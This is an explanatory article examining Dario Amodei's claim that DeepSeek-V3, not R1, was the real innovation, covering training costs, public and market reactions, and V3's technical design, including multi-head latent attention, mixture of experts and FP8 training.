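# Dario Amodei's claim that DeepSeek-V3, not R1, was the real innovation

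## What did Amodei say about V3 and R1?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that DeepSeek-V3 was "the real innovation". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and DeepSeek is a Chinese competitor. That week's news focused instead on a newer DeepSeek model, R1, and on the fall of about 17% in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price after R1's release. Amodei found R1 "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective" and wrote that it "essentially replicates" what OpenAI, another American company, had already done with its o1 model.

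The three releases came within about four months. OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 model, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek (2024) announced V3 on 26 December, and DeepSeek (2025) announced R1 on 20 January, advertising performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". V3 had been available for a month when Amodei wrote. He said people should have taken notice of it when it came out, and that Anthropic certainly had.

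### The two stages of training

His argument depends on how companies build these models. The first stage, and usually the most expensive, is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text. For V3, that collection contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of language and knowledge but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Developers commonly continue with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it produces its own answers and the training process adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. In mathematics, the reward can be based simply on a program's check of the final number.

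In 2024 companies began to use RL specifically to train models to write out long step-by-step working, called a chain of thought, before answering. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how a large-scale RL algorithm teaches o1 to use its chain of thought productively.

Developers measure the computing used in each training stage in GPU hours. One GPU hour is an hour of work by one AI chip. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding the cost of earlier research and experiments. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. The SFT and RL that turned the base model, V3-Base, into the chat model V3 took 5,000 hours, or about $10,000.

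Those proportions explain why Amodei could call V3 a "pure pretrained model". A footnote clarifies that V3 had the tiny amount of RL that was typical before reasoning models. But by DeepSeek's own account, the released V3 already drew on R1 work. Its researchers fine-tuned V3 using reasoning examples generated by an internal R1 model, and they credited this distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) for much of V3's strength in mathematics. Amodei's ranking therefore makes most sense as a comparison between V3-Base and the further training that turned it into R1.

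### How he reached the ranking

Amodei starts with a pattern that he and his future co-founders helped document at OpenAI. All else equal, spending more on training produces a model that does better across a wide range of tasks. To illustrate, he says a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

The price of a given level of ability keeps falling because researchers find better designs and chipmakers produce better chips. An idea that doubles efficiency would cut the price of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. Amodei guesses that such gains together cut costs about fourfold a year. He argues that companies spend the savings on training smarter models because those models are worth so much to them.

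Until 2023 companies had spent mainly on scaling up pretraining. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others turned to RL on chains of thought, which they found greatly improved results in mathematics, competitive programming and other work with answers that a program can check. Every company was still spending so little on this second stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". Amodei called this moment a "crossover point" because the method was powerful and, for a while, also cheap.

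If that is right, a strong base model was the scarce ingredient in early 2025, and DeepSeek had one. Amodei judged that V3 came close to the best American models on some important tasks while costing substantially less to train. He credited engineering, especially in the key-value cache and mixture of experts. The cache stores results for earlier tokens, which the model reuses each time it generates a new one. Mixture of experts saves computation by sending each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. R1 added the RL stage to V3. "Producing R1 given V3 was probably very cheap," he wrote, and several companies could do the same if they had a strong pretrained model. He expected that period to end quickly, since companies were already working to raise their spending on RL to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions.

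Amodei offered all this as his best understanding from the outside. The weakest step in his argument is the inference from R1's low cost to its being "less interesting". A low cost would show that the second stage took little computing, but DeepSeek might still have had to discover something to carry it out. Amodei therefore also needs the claim that OpenAI had already done the same thing, and he supports that only by observing that R1 and o1 appeared to be similar in scale and results.

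### Two judgements on V3

Amodei's praise for V3 was qualified. He calls its innovations "genuine and impressive", but a few lines later he writes that V3 is "not a unique breakthrough" and does not fundamentally change the economics of language models. In his view, DeepSeek had done the difficult and inventive work in V3 rather than R1, but given the industry's falling costs, V3 was about as cheap as one should have expected a model of its quality to be by then, or slightly less cheap. The new fact for Amodei was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving, which he thought geopolitically significant.

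Popular retellings muddled what Amodei said. The technology site BGR reported that he had called V3 "the real breakthrough", which is almost the opposite of his verdict on its cost. *Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mistakenly listed the cache and mixture-of-experts work as features of R1's engineering, when Amodei had cited them as the reason to rank V3 higher.

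### What he left out, and what the ranking was for

The essay never mentions R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made from V3-Base by RL alone, with no SFT first. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the R1 models, describes R1-Zero before R1. R1-Zero is the obvious place to look for a new idea in the R1 project. Amodei gives no reason for leaving it out. He may have thought it unremarkable, or he may simply have been writing about the model in the headlines.

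In his first footnote, Amodei takes no position on reports circulating at the time that DeepSeek had distilled Western models. For the purposes of the essay, he takes DeepSeek at its word about how it trained its models, so his low opinion of R1 does not rest on an accusation that DeepSeek copied other models' outputs.

Amodei calls all of this "just a preamble" to his main subject, the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. He wanted the government to keep and tighten them, at a time when some people thought DeepSeek's success showed they had failed. His account of the two models helps his case. If V3 was on the usual cost trend, the most powerful future models would still need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, as he had assumed all along. If R1 came easily only because RL was still cheap, DeepSeek would stay level with OpenAI only until RL became expensive,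 and after that the number of chips would matter a great deal. But someone who considered R1 a major discovery could accept everything Amodei says about chips, provided they agreed that RL was about to become expensive. This makes it less likely that he ranked V3 above R1 because of his views on export controls, though it plainly suited him to make R1 seem less impressive.

### How people received it

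Simon Willison (2025) summarised the essay on the day it appeared, in a blog post with the same title, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He took the essay's general message to be that V3 fitted the expected trend, and noted that Amodei was "less impressed" by R1. He also pointed out that the essay never mentions that DeepSeek released its models with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

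Some people at American laboratories shared Amodei's view of the trend. One unnamed researcher told Obsolete that DeepSeek's results were within the range that ordinary algorithmic progress would produce (*DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*). The AI critic Gary Marcus thought some of Amodei's arguments were "much weaker than he lets on", but his example was Amodei's forecast of when AI would surpass nearly all humans and how many chips that would take, which doesn't concern V3 or R1.

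Chinese developers were angrier. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collected reactions from WeChat groups of engineers, product managers and investors, many of whom thought that Amodei was not entirely wrong but had left out important facts and sounded "small-minded". "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter," one of them wrote. The newsletter also printed a full rebuttal by a Chinese engineer that had been widely praised in those groups. His view of V3 is close to Amodei's. He writes that DeepSeek's strength comes from pushing engineering to its limits rather than from a revolutionary architecture, and that any well-funded and capable team could have reached the same level by following the established path. But he disagrees with Amodei about whether export controls can decide the race, and insists that DeepSeek could have reached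 R1-Zero's level without any data from OpenAI.

Much of the anger arose because Amodei was judging a rival. *Anthropic CEO* gently points out that Anthropic had no reasoning model on sale at the time, so it could have an interest in playing such models down, though it says Amodei still "makes some great points". A harsher commentary, *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, reports that many Chinese practitioners had publicly said they had lost respect for him. It argues that Anthropic needed to spoil R1's good first impression before releasing its own answer to o1. That motive is a guess, and the commentary misreports Amodei on at least one point. It says he argued that V3 could not have cost only $6 million to train, but he accepted that figure at face value and objected to comparing it with the billions that American companies supposedly spent.

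Amodei did have a conflict of interest, but it fits what he wrote only loosely. He praised V3, the closer competitor to Anthropic's main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave the credit he withheld from R1 to OpenAI, another competitor. On the other hand, ranking base models first suits a company whose best product is not a reasoning model. The conflict doesn't settle whether he was right, but it is a reason to check his claims, and some of them can be checked against DeepSeek's own figures. Amodei claimed that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* shows Sonnet resolving 50.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test drawn from real software projects, against 42.0% for V3. The same table gives less support to his remark that V3 was stronger only on "some very narrow tasks". V3 scores 39.2% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition,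 against 16.0% for Sonnet, and it also leads on several coding tests.

Amodei's claim that V3 matched American models seven to ten months older is less secure. *Anthropic CEO* objects that the Sonnet that outdid V3 at coding was a later version of the model, and that the one in DeepSeek's table dates from October 2024, only two months before V3. *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"* objects more broadly that Amodei relies on internal evaluations Anthropic had not published and compares DeepSeek's published training cost with a vague "few $10M's" for Sonnet. Wolf's objection substantially weakens the claim that Claude was well ahead. It has less effect on the ranking of V3 over R1, because DeepSeek had published detailed reports on both models and anyone could compare them.

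### What he has said since

Schneider (2025) published an interview with Amodei in *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology, on 5 February, a week after the essay. Amodei said he had written the essay because people who had not been following the field were misreading DeepSeek as a sudden collapse in costs. As in the essay, he described V3's base as the first stage and said R1 was "stacked on top of the first and blew up on social media". He said the release contained important innovations and lay on the familiar cost curve. Asked about distillation, he said he had not looked closely at the evidence and did not know whether the reports were accurate.

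DeepSeek reportedly owned some H20 chips, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China. Amodei considered them unsuitable for training and ruled them out for V3's base model, but he thought they might have helped with R1, because a model spends much of its time in RL generating answers, which the H20 does well. He also explained why he had left out open weights, an omission that had bothered Willison and Wolf. He called open weights "mostly" a red herring and said his essay would have read almost the same if DeepSeek had only offered its model as an online service, because he cared that a Chinese company had produced a strong model at all.

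These are his latest known remarks on how V3 and R1 compare. By July 2026, the dispute over Chinese models had shifted to open weights. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*, reported that Amodei had rejected accusations that Anthropic lobbied to ban them.

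## Why did the public react to R1 and not to V3?

People who follow AI closely did react to V3 within a day. DeepSeek released the model's weights without documentation on 25 December 2024 and published the technical report the next day. On 26 December, Willison (2024) wrote in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that the training cost was by far the most interesting detail. He noted that Meta had spent 30.84 million GPU hours on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its open-weight series, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, posted the same day that DeepSeek had trained a frontier-grade model "on a joke of a budget", as quoted in Maginative's *DeepSeek V3 Achieves Frontier AI Performance at a Fraction of the Cost*.

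Longer analyses soon followed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, published *DeepSeek v3* on 31 December with the subtitle "The Six Million Dollar Model". In *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called V3's "shockingly low training cost" the larger story. *DeepSeek: The View from China* (Schneider, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that even people in China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024.

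So the cheap training run that alarmed investors in late January had been public for a month. V3 probably got less attention because it was released at Christmas, but the holiday can't explain why attention stayed low for most of January.

### From R1's release to the crash

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January. The next day President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, which made a cheap Chinese rival look even more striking. Ben Thompson wrote about R1 that Tuesday in Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. A week later he admitted that he had "totally failed to anticipate" how the news would affect the wider debate about America and China.

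The public mostly met DeepSeek through its free phone app. Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes an estimate of about 300,000 downloads a day worldwide when the app entered the American top ten. Anthropic's Claude app had managed about that many in the whole of the previous month. On the morning of Monday 27 January, Michigan Public (2025) reported, DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. (On Android, Mowshowitz found it in eleventh place, behind a tax program and Snapchat.)

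Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day. Fortune (2025) put the loss at roughly $600 billion, then the largest one-day fall in any company's market value. According to the BBC News explainer *DeepSeek*, Nvidia dropped from first to third among the world's most valuable companies, and the Nasdaq lost more than 3%. Nvidia's shares regained 8.8% on the Tuesday, Hoskins and Edwards reported in *US tech stocks steady after DeepSeek AI app shock*.

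Nvidia's shares fell sharply only after DeepSeek's app had reached the top of the chart and the company was in the general news. By then, American markets had traded for four days since R1's release. Participants in a closed-door meeting of Chinese researchers and investors on 26 January, whose discussion Schneider and colleagues translated, thought DeepSeek had begun to weigh on Nvidia the previous Friday. BBC News' *Nvidia shares sink as Chinese AI app spooks markets* attributed the sell-off to the app's "surging popularity". The timing suggests that many investors were responding to the coverage, since anyone who read DeepSeek's papers could have sold days or weeks earlier.

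Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling" and thought the releases were clearly not bad for the company. Thompson was less sure. He agreed that cheaper AI should mean more use of it, and that reasoning models use a lot of computing power to answer, both of which help a chipmaker. But DeepSeek had shown that heavy optimisation could get remarkable results from weaker chips, which cast doubt on the most optimistic forecasts of Nvidia's growth.

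### What R1 had that V3 lacked

Several common explanations for the excitement about R1 apply equally well to V3. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* lists R1's small budget and downloadable weights among the reasons people were excited, but V3 had both too. Downloadable weights mattered more for R1, because o1 was available only through OpenAI, and with R1 a company could run a comparable reasoning model on its own machines.

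The app is a better candidate, since DeepSeek launched it on 10 January, after V3 and before R1. For ten days it offered V3 for free without reaching the top of the chart, so a free app was not enough on its own. Even after R1 arrived, the app answered with V3 unless the user pressed a button marked "DeepThink", so some of the people who made R1 famous must have spent much of their time talking to V3. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), which also gives the launch date, described the app as "powered by the DeepSeek-V3 model".

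R1 attracted developers because of its price. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Altman himself praised R1 for "what they're able to deliver for the price", in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*. V3 was even cheaper, at a standard price of $1.10, but it was new to get a reasoning model like o1 at anything close to R1's price.

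The research group Epoch AI attributed most of the price gap between R1 and o1 to profit margins. It estimated that DeepSeek sold R1 at close to what it cost to run, while OpenAI added a large markup. This is an informed guess, because OpenAI does not publish o1's running costs, and Epoch AI allowed that R1 might also be somewhat more efficient. R1 has exactly the same architecture as V3, so any efficiency in producing each token came from V3, and R1 could add to it only by reaching an answer in fewer tokens. If Epoch AI is right, the price gap, which was the most eye-catching number about R1, resulted largely from how the two companies chose to price their models.

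The clearest remaining difference between the two DeepSeek models is that R1 matched o1. V3 competed with ordinary chat models, and there were several good ones. OpenAI had introduced o1-preview only in September, and many people took it as proof that the company was well ahead. Thompson wrote that R1's existence undid "the o1 mythology", because OpenAI evidently had no secret that others couldn't reproduce. On this account, R1 excited the public because it resembled o1, which is also why Amodei found it uninteresting.

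### Was R1 the first model to show its reasoning?

In footnote 8 of his essay, Amodei suspects that a principal reason R1 drew attention is that it "was the first model to show the user the chain ...", whereas o1 showed only its final answer. He adds that this was a user interface choice, unrelated to the model itself.

R1 was not the first model to show its reasoning. DeepSeek's own R1-Lite preview did so on the company's website in November 2024. Alibaba's QwQ, released later that month, wrote its reasoning out in full, and in December Google did the same with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Amodei also simplified what OpenAI did. ChatGPT hid o1's raw chain of thought but showed users a summary.

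His broader point holds up better, because R1 was the first such model that a mass audience tried. Mowshowitz's early review, *On DeepSeek's r1*, ranked R1 slightly below o1 and called the visible reasoning the best part. In *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, he lists the visible reasoning among the reasons for the app's success, along with the app being free and the news coverage. He quotes the investor Garry Tan, who thought that seeing the reasoning made people trust the answers considerably more. Another commentator pointed out that users can see early on when the model has misunderstood their request.

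Visible reasoning alone did not cause the excitement. DeepSeek had offered it in R1-Lite two months before R1, and the general public hardly noticed. R1-Lite came without a phone app, downloadable weights or a paper.

Showing R1's reasoning was more than an interface choice, because it gave DeepSeek's competitors useful training material as well as pleasing users. Epoch AI notes that limited fine-tuning on reasoning examples can turn a base model into a competent reasoner, which would give OpenAI a commercial reason to keep o1's reasoning secret. Amodei is right, though, that the display isn't evidence of a new training method, since OpenAI could have shown o1's reasoning in September.

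### How V3's price tag moved to R1

Much of the alarm concerned the cost of training, and the widely quoted figure was for V3. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* names the "$6M" training cost as the main headline of the frenzy. That number came from the V3 report, which gave a cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek had published no figure for R1.

*Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (McKenna, 2025), published in Fortune on 27 January, attributes V3's development time and cost to R1. It says that DeepSeek claimed to have made "its new R1 model in two months for under $6 million", or 3% to 5% of what o1 reportedly cost. McKenna also quotes the investor Gavin Baker, who called the cost figure wildly misleading because it left out earlier research and experiments. Baker's objection was sound, but he too treated the figure as R1's cost. *DeepSeek Unstacked*, a round-up published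 by the newsletter company Substack, likewise says that R1 "supposedly cost only $5.6 million to train".

Thompson corrected the mistake on the day of the crash, explaining that DeepSeek had published the training costs with V3 over Christmas. DeepLearning.AI's *How DeepSeek Did It* later put V3's cost at $5.6 million and said that R1's "remains unknown". Epoch AI found that people often confused the two stages of training, and estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million more.

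In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, with supplementary material that put the cost of training V3-Base into R1 at $294,000. People then made the opposite mistake and took the cost of this small second stage for the cost of the whole model. A Reuters headline, reproduced in Slashdot's *China's DeepSeek Says Its Hit AI Model Cost Just $294,000 To Train*, helped to spread the figure. Gizmodo's *We Finally Know How Much It Cost to Train China's Astonishing DeepSeek Model* presents $294,000 as the cost of training R1, attributes the low cost to reinforcement learning, and never mentions V3.

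Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s news story, correctly reports that the $294,000 spent on training R1 came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, but its subheading says that DeepSeek made the model "for $300,000". The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also points out that the $294,000 leaves out the cost of V3.

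ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending* even used the number against Amodei. It said the paper had "completely shot down" his 2024 projection that building a model could eventually cost more than $100 billion, although it mentioned the extra $6 million. The comparison fails with or without the $6 million, because Amodei was forecasting the cost of the most powerful future models.

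The January mistake was much smaller than the September one. Adding $294,000 to V3's $5.576 million gives $5.87 million, so "under $6 million" turned out to be about right for both stages together, although DeepSeek had never claimed it for R1. The September version understated the total by a factor of 20. Both mistakes gave R1 credit for V3's low cost. V3 accounted for 95% of the total, and its low cost had impressed specialists in December. In January that cost was attributed to R1, and in September Gizmodo told its readers that R1's training method was the reason DeepSeek had spent so little.

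### Were the specialists surprised by R1?

Much of the public reaction to R1 was a delayed response to V3, so its size is poor evidence about which model contained the newer ideas. The surprise of people who already knew both models is more informative, but those people disagreed.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought R1 should have surprised nobody and that V3 was "the bigger surprise", though not a very big one. He argued that a reasoning method is an algorithm, and that others were bound to reproduce it quickly. He had bet that a Chinese developer would do so within three months of o1's release. Mowshowitz agreed that a model of this kind was inevitable, but he didn't think anyone should have expected one so good so soon.

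The Chinese specialists at the meeting on 26 January leaned towards Ball's view. According to the summary, R1 caught up quickly partly because the task "was not particularly difficult". Elsewhere in the summary, getting from o1 to R1 is described as not easy, but a follower at least knows the goal.

Thompson spent most of his explanation of the panic on V3, because it had demonstrated much of what was now alarming people. But he found R1-Zero, the model trained by RL alone, more interesting technically. He had already made it his main subject on 21 January, before the app topped the chart and Nvidia's shares crashed.

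## What was new in DeepSeek-V3?

Amodei singled out V3's handling of the key-value (KV) cache and its use of mixture of experts (MoE). But DeepSeek had introduced its cache method seven months earlier, in its previous model, and had published its version of MoE in January 2024.

### The KV cache

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each new token it uses information from all the earlier ones through attention. Attention runs in many parallel units called heads. For every earlier token, each head uses a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how relevant that token is to the new one, and a value, a list that carries the information the head takes from it. The model stores these keys and values in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In long conversations, reading the cache from memory takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

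V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. Ordinary attention would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses these into a single list of 512 numbers, from which learned matrices can rebuild the keys and values for every head. A further 64 numbers, shared by all the heads, record the token's position. MLA therefore stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, about 57 times fewer than ordinary attention.

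V3's cache takes up 70 kilobytes per token across its 61 layers, at two bytes per number, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a 2025 paper by DeepSeek's engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues. Ordinary attention would need 4 megabytes per token. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 gigabytes of cache instead of 400.

But by 2024 most of V3's competitors had already replaced ordinary attention with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) lists eight such sets for Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. The model therefore stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, 3.6 times as many as MLA. Zhao and colleagues report larger gaps for whole models (4.7 times for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and 7.3 times for Llama 3.1 405B), partly because those models have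 more layers than V3.

DeepSeek's own experiments suggested that MLA also produced better models than grouped-query attention, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust them. But working with compressed keys and values takes extra arithmetic. In V3, attention needs as much arithmetic as the rest of the model once the context reaches about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B.

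### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, a router scores 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. An additional shared expert processes every token. According to Zhao and colleagues, training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, both of which use all their parameters for every token.

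Researchers had been building MoE language models since at least 2017. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) changed the design in two ways. First, it replaced a few large experts with many small ones. A router that picks two experts out of 16 has 120 possible combinations. If each expert is split into four and the router picks eight out of 64, the computation stays the same but the number of combinations rises to more than 4.4 billion, so each expert can specialise more narrowly. Second, it added a shared expert. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that this expert captures knowledge useful in every context, which the other experts would otherwise each have to duplicate.

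### What came from V2

DeepSeek never presented either design as new in V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes both as "thoroughly validated in DeepSeek-V2", which the company released in May 2024. Thompson made the same point in Stratechery on the day Nvidia's shares crashed, though he misdated V2's release to January.

The V3 report describes no change to MLA, so the cache improvement that Amodei admired came from V2. SemiAnalysis reports that a whole team spent several months developing it. But Amodei was right that V3 pushed MoE further. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion of them, or about 9%, for each token. V3 is nearly three times as large and uses 5.5%. Most of what DeepSeek added in V3 made it practical to train a model that large and sparse.

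### What V3 added

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. The others learn little, and because the experts sit on different chips, some chips fall behind while the rest wait. Developers usually add an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven routing, but the penalty interferes with the model's main task of predicting text. V3 instead relies mainly on a bias, a number the router adds to each expert's score when it picks the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underused one by the same amount.

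Wang, Gao and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University had published this method in August 2024, in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*. In their 3-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert's load fell from 52% above average to 4% above average, and the model predicted text slightly better. For V3, DeepSeek repeated the comparison on a 229-billion-parameter model. The bias method raised its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 40.2% to 46.3%, but slightly lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

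Another experiment in the V3 report makes the bias look less important. DeepSeek tried an auxiliary loss that balances the experts over a whole batch of text instead of within each sequence, and in small models it did exactly as well as the bias. The gain therefore seems to come from balancing the experts more loosely, which lets them specialise by subject, rather than from removing the auxiliary loss.

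DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after next, a technique called multi-token prediction. DeepSeek credits the idea to *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (April 2024), by Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. Their models predict several future tokens independently, whereas V3 uses its first prediction to help make the second. In DeepSeek's trial on a large model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, while most other scores changed by two points or less. The finished model can also use the extra predictions to write about 1.8 times as fast, because it accepts 85% to 90% of them when it checks them.

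The part of V3 most likely to be a first is its use of FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. In theory this doubles the speed of the main calculations. But 8 bits can represent few distinct values, and one unusually large number can force the software to round away the detail in all the others. DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier would reduce precision only in its own group. It also found that the H800 chip loses precision when adding many products of 8-bit numbers, with errors of nearly 2% in one test. To limit this, it moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

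Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time, and the V3 report cites several earlier papers on it. Zhao and colleagues claim only that no large open-source model had been trained with FP8 before V3. Nobody outside the closed laboratories knows whether they had already used it, and Amodei acknowledged that American companies might already have discovered some of DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

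The last major addition reduced delays from communication between chips. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight machines, and without special measures the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. Epoch AI estimated that, at worst, delivering tokens to their experts would take 11 days, and that all such transfers together could easily take longer than the 55-day training run. DeepSeek's DualPipe algorithm feeds batches of text into the model from both ends of the chain of chips, so one batch's calculations can run while another's data is in transit. It builds on published scheduling methods such as ZeroBubble, from 2023. DeepSeek also wrote its own communication software and sent each token to at most four machines.

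DeepSeek did some of this work in response to export controls. Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100, to comply with American rules, and cut the speed of the links between chips in the same machine from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. Zhao and colleagues write that they avoided one common way of dividing up the training work because of those slower links. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He may well be right, since MLA and FP8 save money on any chip, but the controls did influence how DeepSeek organised the training.

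### Is the $5.576 million figure believable?

DeepSeek's figure includes 119,000 GPU hours spent extending V3 to handle longer texts. It excludes earlier research, such as the months of work on MLA.

Epoch AI used the model's size to check the largest part of the figure. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done that in 55 days at 23% of their peak FP8 speed. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting. If anything, it thought the low utilisation made the run look surprisingly expensive, and attributed this to the difficulty of training MoE models.

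Zhao and colleagues later published measurements that fit DeepSeek's account. They report 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. Their utilisation of 39% to 44% looks much higher than Epoch AI's, but they measure it against the chips' 16-bit peak, which is half the FP8 peak. These are DeepSeek's own numbers, so they show only that its account is consistent. As Amodei pointed out, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of training tokens.

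### Was V3 "on trend"?

Amodei argued that V3's cost was "on trend". He guessed that training costs fall about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected a model of the same quality to cost three to four times less by then. He also thought V3 was worse than the leading American models, which accounted for another factor of two. By his estimate, a training cost about eight times lower would therefore be on trend.

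V3 would match the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.576 million. Amodei's verdict depends on Sonnet's cost, which he gave only as "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper and fell short of the trend. If it cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and slightly beat it.

The other inputs matter just as much. If only nine months separated the two models, the expected factor drops from eight to 5.7, and V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost $32 million. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, the expected factor halves to four, and V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $22 million. Test scores don't show which model was better, because V3 led in mathematics and Sonnet in practical coding.

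V3's efficiency gain looks much larger when it is compared with a model whose training figures are published. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3, and used about 11 times as many GPU hours to train it. V3-Base outscores it on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report. At Amodei's rate, five months of progress should have cut training costs by a factor of about 1.8. Some of the gap reflects Llama's inefficiency, though, because Meta chose a design that uses every parameter for every token. Amodei was comparing V3 with the best American laboratories, which do not publish such figures.

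Outside estimates of those laboratories are rough. In January 2025 Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind them in software efficiency, which supports Amodei. A footnote to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations and gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little further computing. Since nearly all of R1's total went into V3, this implies that GPT-4o took ten times as many operations to train as V3. That is slightly more than Amodei's factor of eight, though it compares operations rather than dollars.

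Amodei also pointed out that Sonnet's price was about a tenth of the price of the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. He said V3's saving was smaller. Prices are a poor guide to training costs, because they also depend on the cost of running the model and the seller's profit.

It is therefore plausible that V3 was roughly on trend for a leading laboratory, but the published figures do not support Amodei's stronger claim that it was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

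### What V3 owed to R1

V3's test scores also depend partly on an internal R1-series model, whose outputs DeepSeek used to fine-tune V3. That model's answers were accurate but long and badly formatted, and it tended to overthink. So DeepSeek trained an intermediate model for each subject, such as mathematics or coding, on both ordinary answers and R1's, and used RL to blend the two styles. It then kept the intermediate models' best answers as training examples for V3.

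To measure the effect, DeepSeek tried the method on an older model, V2.5. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its answers became about twice as long. V3 scored 90.2%.

DeepSeek used answers from an R1-series model to fine-tune V3's chat model, so the chat model's lead over Sonnet in mathematics is not purely a result of pretraining. The $5.576 million training figure probably doesn't include the cost of that R1-series model. V3-Base's scores are a cleaner measure of the pretraining because they predate the fine-tuning. V3-Base scored 61.6% on the MATH test, against 49.0% for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B.

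### Who used V3's design afterwards?

Several other companies built on V3's architecture. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, combines MLA with small and shared experts as V3 does, but has 384 experts to choose from in each layer and half as many attention heads. France's Mistral followed the design in Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI used MLA in GLM-5 in February 2026. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 models of 2025 also use many small experts, but they kept grouped-query attention and have no shared expert.

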